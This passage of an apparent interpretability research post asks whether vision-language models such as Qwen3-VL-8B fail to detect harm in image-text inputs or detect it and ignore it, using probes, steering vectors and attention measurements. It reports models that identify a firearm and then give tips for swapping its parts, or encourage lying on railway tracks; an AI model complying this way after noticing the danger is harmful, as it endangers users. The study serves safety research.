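The differences for Qwen are within the margin of error. For InternVL, the local version's advantage disappears once recognising the format no longer helps. Swapping directions between pairs also leaves InternVL's AUROC almost unchanged, at 86.3 to 89.4 on all inputs.

One result does favour local directions. Using the most distant pairs instead of the nearest ones reduced Qwen's AUROC to 49.2. But switching pairs changes the midpoints as well as the directions, and a badly placed midpoint shifts an input's score even if the direction is right. If the directions for harm were unrelated across regions, combining all the pairs should have worked badly too.

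The success of local directions is therefore not evidence against one global factor, and for Qwen the comparison mildly supports a shared direction. The comparison is weaker evidence about combined harm, because most of the pairs change what the user asks for in the text. Only 30 inputs relied on an ordinary picture. On those, the local version did better for Qwen and the global version for InternVL.

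### Never computed, or computed and ignored?

When a VLM encourages someone to lie down on railway tracks, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected the danger without this affecting its answer. The second failure also occurs in some text models, which detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half of them to SIUO items. In 37%, the model seemed not to notice the risky detail in the picture. In the other 63%, it mentioned the detail but raised no concern. For example, it identified a firearm and then gave tips for swapping its parts. So in most cases, the model did not simply miss the detail. But under either explanation, we would expect an answer that mentions the gun and not the danger.

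The attention measurements are also inconclusive. In explicitly harmful requests, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention that went to text. In the failed image cases, visual tokens with harmful meanings received 3.0% of the attention that went to the image. An image has many more tokens than a short request, so each visual token would get a smaller share even if the model spread its attention evenly.

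Steering experiments give some support to the second explanation. Xiao and colleagues started with the difference between the model's representations of explicitly harmful requests that it refused and risky image-text inputs that it answered. They adjusted this vector using 300 risky inputs and 217 ordinary questions, then added it to the representation of every input. The share of unsafe answers on SIUO fell from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement in safety didn't come only from more refusals.

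A fixed vector contains no information about the particular photo or request, so the model must still have identified what to warn about, though possibly only after the vector made it more cautious. Giving the steered model the same SIUO photos with harmless questions would show whether it had become more accurate or just more inclined to warn.

The two explanations make different predictions about inputs that a model currently answers unsafely:

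| Measurement | Harm never computed | Harm computed but ignored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction, compared with harmless combinations | no consistent difference | a similar difference across topics |
| Linear probe on new mismatch cases | close to chance | well above chance |
| Interaction copied in from a similar input that led to a warning | the model may start to warn | little change |
| Photo replaced by a plain description, such as "I am on railway tracks" | recognition fails here too, unless vision was the problem | the probe detects harm in both versions |

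Asking the model whether the combination is dangerous gives less decisive evidence, because the question could cause it to compute the answer for the first time. A probe should therefore use activations from before the question appears.

The copying test matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues' logistic probe perfectly detected harmful image-text combinations in Qwen2.5-VL, which had learned to refuse them. Removing the probe's direction reduced safe answers by 7.5 percentage points, but removing random directions reduced them by 10.5 points, so the refusals evidently didn't depend on the probe's direction.
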